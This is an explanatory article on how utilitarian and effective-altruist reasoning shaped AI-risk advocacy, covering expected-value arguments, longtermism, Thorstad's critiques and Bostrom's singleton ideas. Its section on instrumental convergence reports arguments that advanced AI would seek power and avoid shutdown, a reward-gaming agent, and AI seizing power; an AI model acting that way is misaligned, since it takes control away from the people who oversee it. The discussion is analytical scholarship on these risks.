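# Utilitarian and Effective-Altruist Reasoning in AI-Risk Advocacy, and Its Critics

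## Utilitarianism, effective altruism and the first warnings about AI

Part of the early movement to warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) used utilitarian reasoning, adding up the expected benefits and harms to everyone who might ever live and concluding that preventing human extinction came first. Many of the people who reasoned this way belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement named in 2011 that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Libertarians, nationalists and writers on the left dispute this reasoning on different grounds. Some critics say it led people to favour global governance and limits on computing power, and some think those remedies are more dangerous than AI. Other utilitarians accept the method but weigh the benefits and harms differently, and want AI sooner.

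### The moral theory

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. When a town council sets the speed limit on the road past a school, a councillor whose daughter walks along that road will want it as low as possible. If she is a utilitarian, she must be impartial, giving her daughter's safety the same weight as that of any other child or of a stranger driving through. She must also aggregate, which means adding up everyone's gains and losses, including the few minutes that several thousand drivers would each lose every day, and accepting that enough small losses can outweigh a grave one.

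*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and other defenders of the theory, points out that most people already accept such trade-offs on the roads, since extremely low speed limits would save lives but hardly anyone wants them. The chapter also concludes from aggregation that preventing enough mild headaches is better than saving one life, which many readers will reject.

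According to the textbook, almost all utilitarians advise following ordinary rules, such as those against lying and stealing, because this usually leads to better results than calculating the consequences of each act. Critics who claim that the theory permits any means to a good end have to account for that advice. The textbook also concedes that the end does justify the means in exceptional cases, which defenders of the theory have to address.

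Nobody knows in advance how an act will turn out, so utilitarians usually work with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a rescue service can carry out only one of two operations. One has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, and the other has a 50 per cent chance of saving 150.

- 10% × 1,000 lives = 100 expected lives
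- 50% × 150 lives = 75 expected lives

The riskier operation has the higher expected value, although nine times out of ten it will save nobody. Economists use the same method, which becomes distinctively utilitarian only when the quantity being multiplied is everybody's wellbeing. A small probability of success is then no objection to a plan if the stakes are large enough to make up for it.

The size of the stakes depends on whose welfare counts. A couple might be deciding whether to have a child who would lead a happy life and whose birth would leave everyone else exactly as well off. On the total view, people who might never exist count, so adding a happy life makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an act is good or bad only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the child's future happiness gives the couple no moral reason to have the child. The philosopher Jan Narveson,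 quoted in the textbook's chapter on *Population Ethics*, described himself as "neutral about making happy people".

The gap between the two views becomes enormous when the case is extinction rather than the childless couple. Killing eight billion people is wrong on both views, but only the total view also counts the loss of every happy life that would have followed, perhaps over billions of years.

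Each view has awkward implications. The total view multiplies the number of people by their average wellbeing, so a world of 100 people at level 10 is as good as one of 200 people at level 5. By the same arithmetic, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who raised the problem, called this the repugnant conclusion. On the person-affecting side, many philosophers who deny that an extra happy person improves the world still think that an extra life of utter wretchedness makes it worse, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics?* (2014) observes, and they need to explain the difference. One compromise is to give possible people some weight, but less than actual people. Mathematical results show that no theory of population can satisfy every principle people find obvious,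 so an awkward implication is not enough by itself to reject either view.

### From mailing lists to a movement

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, traces worry about intelligent machines through publications going back many decades. The people who turned this worry into a cause met in the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of libertarian transhumanists. Transhumanists want technology to extend human lifespans and abilities. *A double feature on the Extropians* names the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, the self-taught AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson among the prominent members.

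In an October 1997 post headed *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a member of the Extropian mailing list asked whether someone could count as an Extropian while believing that only a worldwide dictatorship would prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth. A year later, members spent two weeks discussing the "singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence would transform the world. The *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) open with Hal Finney examining the idea that people could no more understand such minds than insects can understand human society.

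Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, told a mailing list about a new World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to make transhumanism a more respectable, mainstream academic discipline. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named the gravest dangers "existential risks" and defined them as those whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term now refers to risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The older definition covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, which might include machines, so the difference matters to anyone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor.

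Bostrom ranked the sudden ways humanity could go extinct roughly by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the same paper, however, he recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers.

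Yudkowsky also began by wanting to build advanced AI. The first mission of the Singularity Institute, which published his early work and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features that a benevolent machine mind would need. Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom and his colleagues, that Yudkowsky's excitement later turned to terror.

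In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). AI was a minor subject at first. Ough describes a handful of researchers who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and also on catastrophic risks. AI became more prominent in the early 2010s, when Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophes and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The institute closed in April 2024 after years of friction with the university. Much of this history comes from participants. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers hired, warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his account will be neither unbiased nor complete.

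Effective altruism developed alongside FHI but had a different origin. In 1971 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, writing about the suffering in what is now Bangladesh, asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save the child, he argued, and distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to give much more to people dying far away. The argument changed the life of Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early recruits at FHI. In 2009 Ord met William MacAskill, a graduate student, and after a five-hour conversation in a graveyard they set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.

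The name came two years later, when seventeen people voted on what to call an umbrella charity and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill has dated the vote to both 3 and 5 December 2011. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), his account of the vote, shows how close the group felt to utilitarianism. "Utilitarian" was on the shortlist of words, and "Effective Utilitarian Community" was among the candidate names. MacAskill had also called his own circle the "utilitarianesque community" in an October 2011 email. Others had used the phrase "effective altruism" before the vote, and the movement's origins remain in dispute.

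Effective altruism turned towards AI gradually. An early member, commenting in 2025 under *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* on the movement's forum, remembered an online group that cared only about global poverty, then a student group of 2015 to 2017 in which AI was a marginal topic, and by 2025 a movement preoccupied with AI. This is the memory of one person who disapproved of the change, but a 2017 survey of 1,843 members supports the account of the middle period. In that survey, 41 per cent named extreme poverty as a top priority and 16 per cent named AI. The philosopher David Edmonds told The New Republic, in *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, that the shift attracted people from Silicon Valley whose instincts did not always match those of the founders.

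### Four groups

A person can be a utilitarian, an effective altruist, a longtermist or someone worried about AI without being any of the others. The four groups are easy to confuse because they overlap a great deal and share so many friends and offices.

Jeremy Bentham, who developed utilitarianism systematically in the eighteenth century, was a utilitarian long before effective altruism or warnings about AI existed. Peter Singer is both a utilitarian and an effective altruist, but his pond argument concerns people alive now and does not depend on any premise about the far future. A utilitarian who takes a person-affecting view has much less reason to prioritize distant generations.

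Effective altruists need not be utilitarians. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes EA as the project of working out how to do the most good with given resources, and then acting on the answer. He argues that, unlike utilitarianism, EA does not require people to sacrifice their own interests, permit violating people's rights for a good end, or equate the good with the sum of wellbeing. The leaders who endorsed the Centre's similar definition included Singer, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute, and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works only on poverty. Endorsing that definition did not commit Hassenfeld to utilitarianism, longtermism or any opinion about AI.

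MacAskill says he designed his definition to suit many moral outlooks, so it is weak evidence of how members think. The 2017 survey is somewhat better evidence. Just over half of respondents (52.8 per cent) said they leaned towards utilitarianism, a far higher share than one would expect among the public. But the sample was self-selected, and MacAskill later found that at least one respondent had misunderstood the term.

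Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. Bostrom argued along these lines years before effective altruism had a name, most famously in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He denies that the case depends on utilitarianism, and *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom 2011) holds that many theories of value give enormous weight to reducing existential risks. Concern for later generations also doesn't have to lead to a focus on AI. John Broome, one of the thinkers to whom Ough says longtermism is indebted, wrote a book on the ethics of climate change.

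Most people worried about AI have no connection with the other three groups. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Bostrom thanks in the 2002 paper, published a warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *Wired* in 2000, before effective altruism existed. In September 2026, while Trump administration officials were denouncing the movement, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cited a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The movement has some thousands of members, too few to include all these people, though it may have influenced what they heard.

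### The dispute and the evidence

Bostrom's 2002 paper also uses the term "singleton", which recurs in the political dispute, to mean a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. His examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence. Practical proposals more often concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A compute restriction is any rule that limits, licenses or monitors access to large amounts of compute.

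Critics who fear controls on AI more than AI itself warn of lock-in, an irreversible state of the world such as a global tyranny. A permanent tyranny would itself meet the definition of an existential risk, so advocates have to include it in their own calculations. Critics on the left tend to object to the calculations themselves. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported the complaint that the movement avoids structural problems and retreats into abstract mathematics. Successionism, at the far end of the debate, is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

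The charge that utilitarian reasoning produced dangerous policies combines claims about logic, who believed what, who had influence, and which danger is greater, and these claims require different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Do the premises really lead to putting extinction first, to a singleton, or to faster AI? |
| Historical and financial records | Who founded, paid for and staffed the organisations, and when? |
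| Surveys and experiments | Who holds these views, and do utilitarian leanings go together with worry about AI or support for strict controls? |
| Policy texts | What would a given compute restriction forbid, and who would enforce it? |
| Case studies | Did people from the movement change the outcome of a particular decision? |
| Risk comparisons | Is restricting AI more dangerous than the alternatives? |

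## The expected-value argument for putting extinction first

For anyone who accepts the total view and reasons with expected value, the argument for putting extinction first needs only an estimate of how much future there is to lose. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) provided one, and advocates and critics have argued over such estimates ever since.

### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom starts from the fact that stars with nobody nearby give off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If technology could turn each star's output into 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human lives at a time. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling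 those stars forfeits 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. If ten billion biological people lived around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives per second. He says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge.

To turn lost lives into lost value he needs three moral premises:

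- Lives in such a civilisation would be worth living.
- A happy life adds as much value when many other happy people exist as when few do.
- A happy life counts the same whenever someone lives it.

Bostrom considers the first assumption undemanding, since most people think that even present lives are usually worth living. The other two do not require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure can accept them, and Bostrom thinks the conclusion would survive some relaxation of both. But they can be relaxed only so far. If we discount future wellbeing by 1 per cent a year, a happy life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a happy life today, and happy lives on the timescale of galaxies count for almost nothing.

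### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom concludes that preventing extinction should take priority over speeding up technology. If settling the supercluster one second sooner creates 10²⁹ lives, faster technology would do more good than nearly all charities. But a civilisation that destroys itself loses its whole future, while one that develops slowly loses only the first few years of it.

Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would produce value at a steady rate of *v* per year for *T* years, until its resources run out.

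- Raising the probability of getting there by Δp adds Δp × *v* × *T*.
- Arriving *d* years late costs at most *v* × *d*.
- The two are equal when *d* = Δp × *T*.

If the future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or ten million years. The rate *v* cancels out, so the result is the same whether each second is worth ten trillion lives or 10²⁹. The rule slightly understates the acceptable delay, because delay loses no value in the futures where humanity goes extinct anyway.

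The result depends heavily on *T*, the number of years civilisation would last. If *T* is only 10,000, the same one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies waiting a century, and if *T* is 1,000, it justifies waiting a decade. The calculation also assumes that waiting reduces the risk and that no other disaster strikes in the meantime, which utilitarians who favour speed can question. With *T* in the billions, however, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

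### Maxipok

Bostrom had introduced a rule of thumb to the same effect, "maxipok", a year earlier, and he later restated it for anyone acting out of impartial concern. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad, maxipok takes account of how likely the catastrophe is. No act can rule out extinction, so the worst possible result is always the same, and maximin would imply that everyone should enjoy themselves while they can.

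The rule treats all OK outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, argues on longtermist premises that this can make it harmful. In its example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. The new government would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. If a good future without it is worth 100, the expected values are:

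- No world government: 99% × 100 = 99
- World government: 100% × 95 = 95

Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, even though it has the lower expected value. The numbers are invented, and if the permanent loss were half a per cent, the world government would have the higher expected value. But the example is relevant to the political dispute, because the complaint that this way of thinking leads to global government applies more to maxipok than to the full expected-value calculation.

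Bostrom defends putting extinction first by suggesting that futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between, perhaps because any decent civilisation eventually reaches something near the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. If futures vary continuously in quality, a longtermist also has to worry about which values and institutions become permanent.

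### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves turned Bostrom's argument into a more general thesis. Strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefit comes then. Such decisions include how to spend charitable money and which career to choose. The far future here starts about a century from now.

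Longtermists need to explain how anyone could influence the far future, since the effects of most acts fade or become unpredictable. They answer that some conditions, once the world enters them, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the obvious example. Another is rule by a superintelligence, which could copy itself indefinitely and never age, whether it had seized power or a dictator had installed it to preserve his ideology. An act that slightly raises the chance of the world entering a good lasting condition rather than a bad one therefore has effects that do not fade.

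Greaves and MacAskill also try to rely less on speculation about space. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, but they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure is the number of lives if ten billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years, with no space settlement and no conscious machines.

Greaves and MacAskill are stricter than Bostrom about discounting and concede that even a modest discount rate would defeat the argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

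"The Case for Strong Longtermism" extends its thesis to people who are not utilitarians by arguing that almost any moral theory tells us to choose a near-best option when the stakes are enormous, the personal sacrifice is small and no serious rights are in the way. The paper denies that this reasoning would have justified the guillotine, even if the French Revolution made the world more liberal in the long run. It argues that rights against such treatment are close to absolute, and that there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. Critics who accuse longtermists of justifying atrocities need to show that this answer fails.

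### How AI came near the top of the list

Effective altruists commonly rank causes by multiplying three factors: scale (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how little money and work already go into it) and tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve). Neglectedness matters because the first money spent on a problem usually does more good than money added later. A gift of $3 million increases a $30 million field by a tenth and a $3 billion field by a thousandth.

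If future people count, an extinction risk is larger in scale than any disease. AI safety also looked neglected in 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill found only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on it. They estimated how many lives, or the equivalent, $100 would save in several fields.

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
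|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets against malaria (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In Greaves and MacAskill's table, AI safety is the only one of the three long-term causes that beats bed nets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers have counted asteroids, and health economists have priced better disease surveillance. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, and it leads the table largely because their guesses about it are higher.

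### Bed nets against AI safety

GiveWell estimated that about $4,000 spent on bed nets saves a life, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent it in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

- 0.1% × 1% = 1 in 100,000, the reduction in risk from $1 billion
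- $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it buys a reduction of 1 in a trillion
- 1 in a trillion × 10¹⁴ lives = 100 lives

Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows which matters most. The eight billion in the table below is roughly the number of people alive now. The 5 per cent risk is the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share prevented by $1 billion | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 |
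|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 10²⁴ | 10 million |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 10¹⁴ | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| 5% | 1% | 8 billion | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 8 billion | 0.004 |

The expected value depends most on the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill's highest and lowest estimates of that number differ by a factor of ten billion, while raising the risk from 0.1 to 5 per cent changes the result only fiftyfold. If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, AI safety comes out ahead even on inputs that they regard as unreasonably pessimistic. If only present people count, the result can go either way, depending on the share of catastrophes that money would prevent, which nobody has measured.

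That share has probably fallen for each new dollar as the field has grown. Pierson and Gibert say in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Greaves and MacAskill say neglectedness is crucial to their case, and that they are unsure whether the case would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future.

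### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it always allows a large enough prize to outweigh a near-certain loss. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, count fanaticism among the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

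They have two replies. One draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success and a far bigger prize. Anyone who prefers each gamble to the one before ends up choosing an enormous prize that they will almost certainly not win. Anyone who stops along the way has to say that, at some point, no prize however large could make up for a tiny drop in probability. Rejecting fanaticism therefore also means accepting something hard to believe.

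The other reply is that the chances are not so tiny. People wear cycling helmets even though the risk of death is only one in a million over 35 miles. Greaves and MacAskill guess that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. But in one of their examples, a single donor's gift of $10,000 reduces the risk by only one in ten billion, and they can think of few everyday precautions against anything so unlikely.

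Someone could also deny that value rises without limit as the population grows. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, and rejects trading a guarantee of that world for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If value has an upper limit, extinction would still forfeit a great deal, but the possibility of a much larger population would no longer be enough to show that preventing extinction should come first.

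### People who may never exist, and effects nobody can foresee

Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, which leaves possible people out of the sum. On this view, sudden extinction would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, since each of the six billion people then living would lose about 40 years of life on average. Preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". However, if some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, they could have an astronomical amount to gain, but they would need the technology before they died of old age. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against the speed of technological development.

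Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from an asteroid because a machine that took power, or a dictator who controlled a superintelligence, might fill the galaxy with conscious beings. A vast population would then exist whether or not such a takeover happened, and AI safety work would affect how well those beings lived. Under most person-affecting theories, this can be a reason to act, although the strictest do not allow comparisons between futures that contain different people. The reply does not apply to asteroids, and it shifts the argument from preventing extinction to preventing a bad future from being locked in.

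Another objection is that we know too little about the long-term effects of our actions. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a medieval longtermist might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They reply that expected value is meant for decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. Unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out, and the argument only has to assume that AI safety work is more likely to help than to harm.

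The philosopher David Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that campaigns about extinction had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson doubted this, pointing to the many jobs and grants in other areas of AI ethics. They disagreed about whether recent work, whose effects were only a few years old, had done good or harm.

### Thorstad on how long the future would last

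Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, is a consequentialist, meaning he judges acts by their results. He grants the total view and expected value for the sake of argument but disputes the *T* in Bostrom's sum. In the simplest model in his *High risk, low reward*, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1 per cent, almost a thousand.

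If each century of life has value *v* and carries an extinction risk *r*, surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r* in total, counting that century and the chance of later ones. An act that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it gains *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*. Removing the risk completely for a hundred years therefore gains only one extra century's worth of life. Taking one percentage point off a 20 per cent risk gains five years' worth, compared with ten million in Bostrom's calculation. In this model, higher risk reduces the value of the future that survival would secure, although people usually cite high risk as a reason for urgency.

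Longtermists can escape this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries, then falls permanently to 0.01 per cent per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value drops to three centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds daily for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second might do better to enjoy the time left.

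Thorstad considers whether growing human wisdom, or the tendency of richer societies to spend more on safety, could make risk fall so far and stay there, and he finds neither sufficient. In a footnote he sets aside a further possibility, that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a "singleton", a single entity able to manage every risk. This is a large omission, since some longtermists rely on that hope. The astronomical figures require something that keeps risk low for ages, and a singleton is one candidate. It is a stronger candidate for anyone who accepts Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some invention could destroy civilisation unless governance becomes much stronger.

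*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the point to published estimates. Bostrom had calculated that if a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, removing a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk is worth a hundred million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below two in a million, about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century. Thorstad also recalculated a well-known study of protection against engineered diseases, in which one model had put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once he included a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1 per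 cent, the cost stayed close to the study's original estimate.

His remaining objection is that estimates such as 10²⁴ start from how many people a planet or galaxy could support, even though birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep their populations steady.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make preventing extinction extremely valuable. He supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce extinction risk to almost nothing, and a 10 per cent chance that people saved from one disaster would survive the others long enough to do so. Together these assumptions divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which barely matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people. A commenter pointed out that the argument now depends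 on further assumptions, including a technology powerful enough to eliminate every other risk, and would be less attractive to many donors.

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he hears this kind of reply whenever he presents a paper. He said longtermists can always give up a few zeros, but they cannot keep doing so for every objection. Whether he is right depends on how many zeros they start with. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, AI safety beats bed nets by a factor of 40 trillion with 10²⁴ future lives and by a factor of 4,000 with 10¹⁴. Dividing by 100 for future risks and by another 100 for low birth rates puts bed nets ahead in the smaller case but leaves AI safety ahead by a factor of 4 billion in the larger one. Readers who consider lasting safety a serious possibility and trust the larger population figures will not find Thorstad's corrections decisive.

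### Thorstad on whether AI is dangerous

The expected-value calculation also requires a probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a leading argument for taking that probability seriously. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems with many different goals will seek it and end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that finding something useful is very different from pursuing it by any means. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

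He discusses a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that under most of the goals an agent could have, it would do better to keep its options open and therefore to avoid shutdown. He objects that counting possible goals is little guide to which goals training will produce. He accepts that training goes wrong, as in an experiment where an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. But he argues that such cases involve simple systems and fall far short of a desire to take over the world. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

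That last piece of evidence is weak. GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and a good answer in conversation shows that a system understands what people want but does not establish how it will behave during long tasks with little supervision. Finding flaws in the leading arguments for AI risk also does not show that the risk is low enough to favour bed nets. With 10¹⁴ future lives and the other inputs unchanged, the risk of an AI catastrophe would have to be below about one in four million. The objection has much more force against someone who counts only people alive now, because AI safety then has the higher expected value only if the risk is above roughly 0.3 per cent.

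### Counting only people alive today

Many people put the risk above 0.3 per cent. If the chance of AI killing everyone in the next few decades is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 400 million lives, without counting anyone yet to be born. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruism had entered a new phase in 2024 and 2025 that focused on AI, and that some people now argued that nobody needs to be a longtermist to worry about AI.

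Whether this simpler case succeeds depends partly on who is deciding. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent and $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes, $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected 0.08 present lives, about three times as many as $100 spent on bed nets. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious risk estimate of 0.1 per cent, AI safety costs $12,500 per life, and a donor should buy nets instead. A government might still fund AI safety. If each person saved gains 40 years, the average Bostrom uses, the cost is about $300 per year of life, and Thorstad notes that many governments value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars. All these figures assume that the catastrophe would come while most people now alive are still living, and they still rest on a guess about what the money would achieve.

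Spending on research, testing and ordinary safety rules can be justified without counting astronomical numbers of future people, if the near-term risk is around 1 per cent and the work is reasonably effective. The claim that preventing extinction comes before everything else does depend on those numbers. Derek Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If only present people count, however, the second war kills 80 million more people than the first, which is terrible but much smaller than the first war's nearly eight billion deaths.

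Long delays are also no longer justified. One percentage point of extinction risk equals an expected loss of 80 million present lives, and about 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, which is a large assumption, reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of about sixteen months instead of ten million years.

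## The argument from dangerous technologies to global government

Bostrom gave two reasons for wanting a singleton, a single decision-making power that might keep humanity safe in the long run. In the early 2000s he feared that unrestrained competition would gradually eliminate everything people value. In 2019 he added that one invention might devastate civilisation unless governments could watch everyone and a world authority could restrain governments.

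### Singletons and ruinous competition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls any power a singleton if it can defeat every threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton need not run people's daily lives. For example, a superintelligent machine could enforce a few security rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

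*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) explains why competition might make a singleton necessary. Bostrom imagines a technology for copying human minds into computers. The copies could double in number within days, so the population would outgrow the economy and push incomes down towards subsistence. Copies that outsourced arithmetic, language and even decision-making to specialised modules would undercut those that did their own thinking. Systems without consciousness might end up running a rich and busy economy that benefited nobody. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do nothing except work, because joking, dancing and raising children no longer help anyone compete.

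A country that taxed the mindless systems and subsidised minds that still enjoyed life would probably grow more slowly than its rivals. If it grew by 2 per cent a year and a rival that started at the same size grew by 3 per cent, its economy would be about 38 per cent as large as the rival's after one century and less than 1 per cent as large after five centuries. Bostrom concludes that only a power without rivals could keep up such a policy permanently.

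Bostrom doesn't predict this future, and he sees no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that competition leads there. The scenario also relies on mind-copying, which nobody has achieved. But he lists nearer problems that a singleton might solve, including arms races and one state or group using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, since political units have been growing since hunter-gatherer bands. He also warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", because no other states would remain if it turned bad, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

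### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes the fact that people have not yet drawn a black ball to luck, and they would have no way to un-invent one.

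His main example is a variation on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his variation, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but employees would leak the secret and students would rediscover it. Some people would use the method for extortion or revenge, and others out of curiosity.

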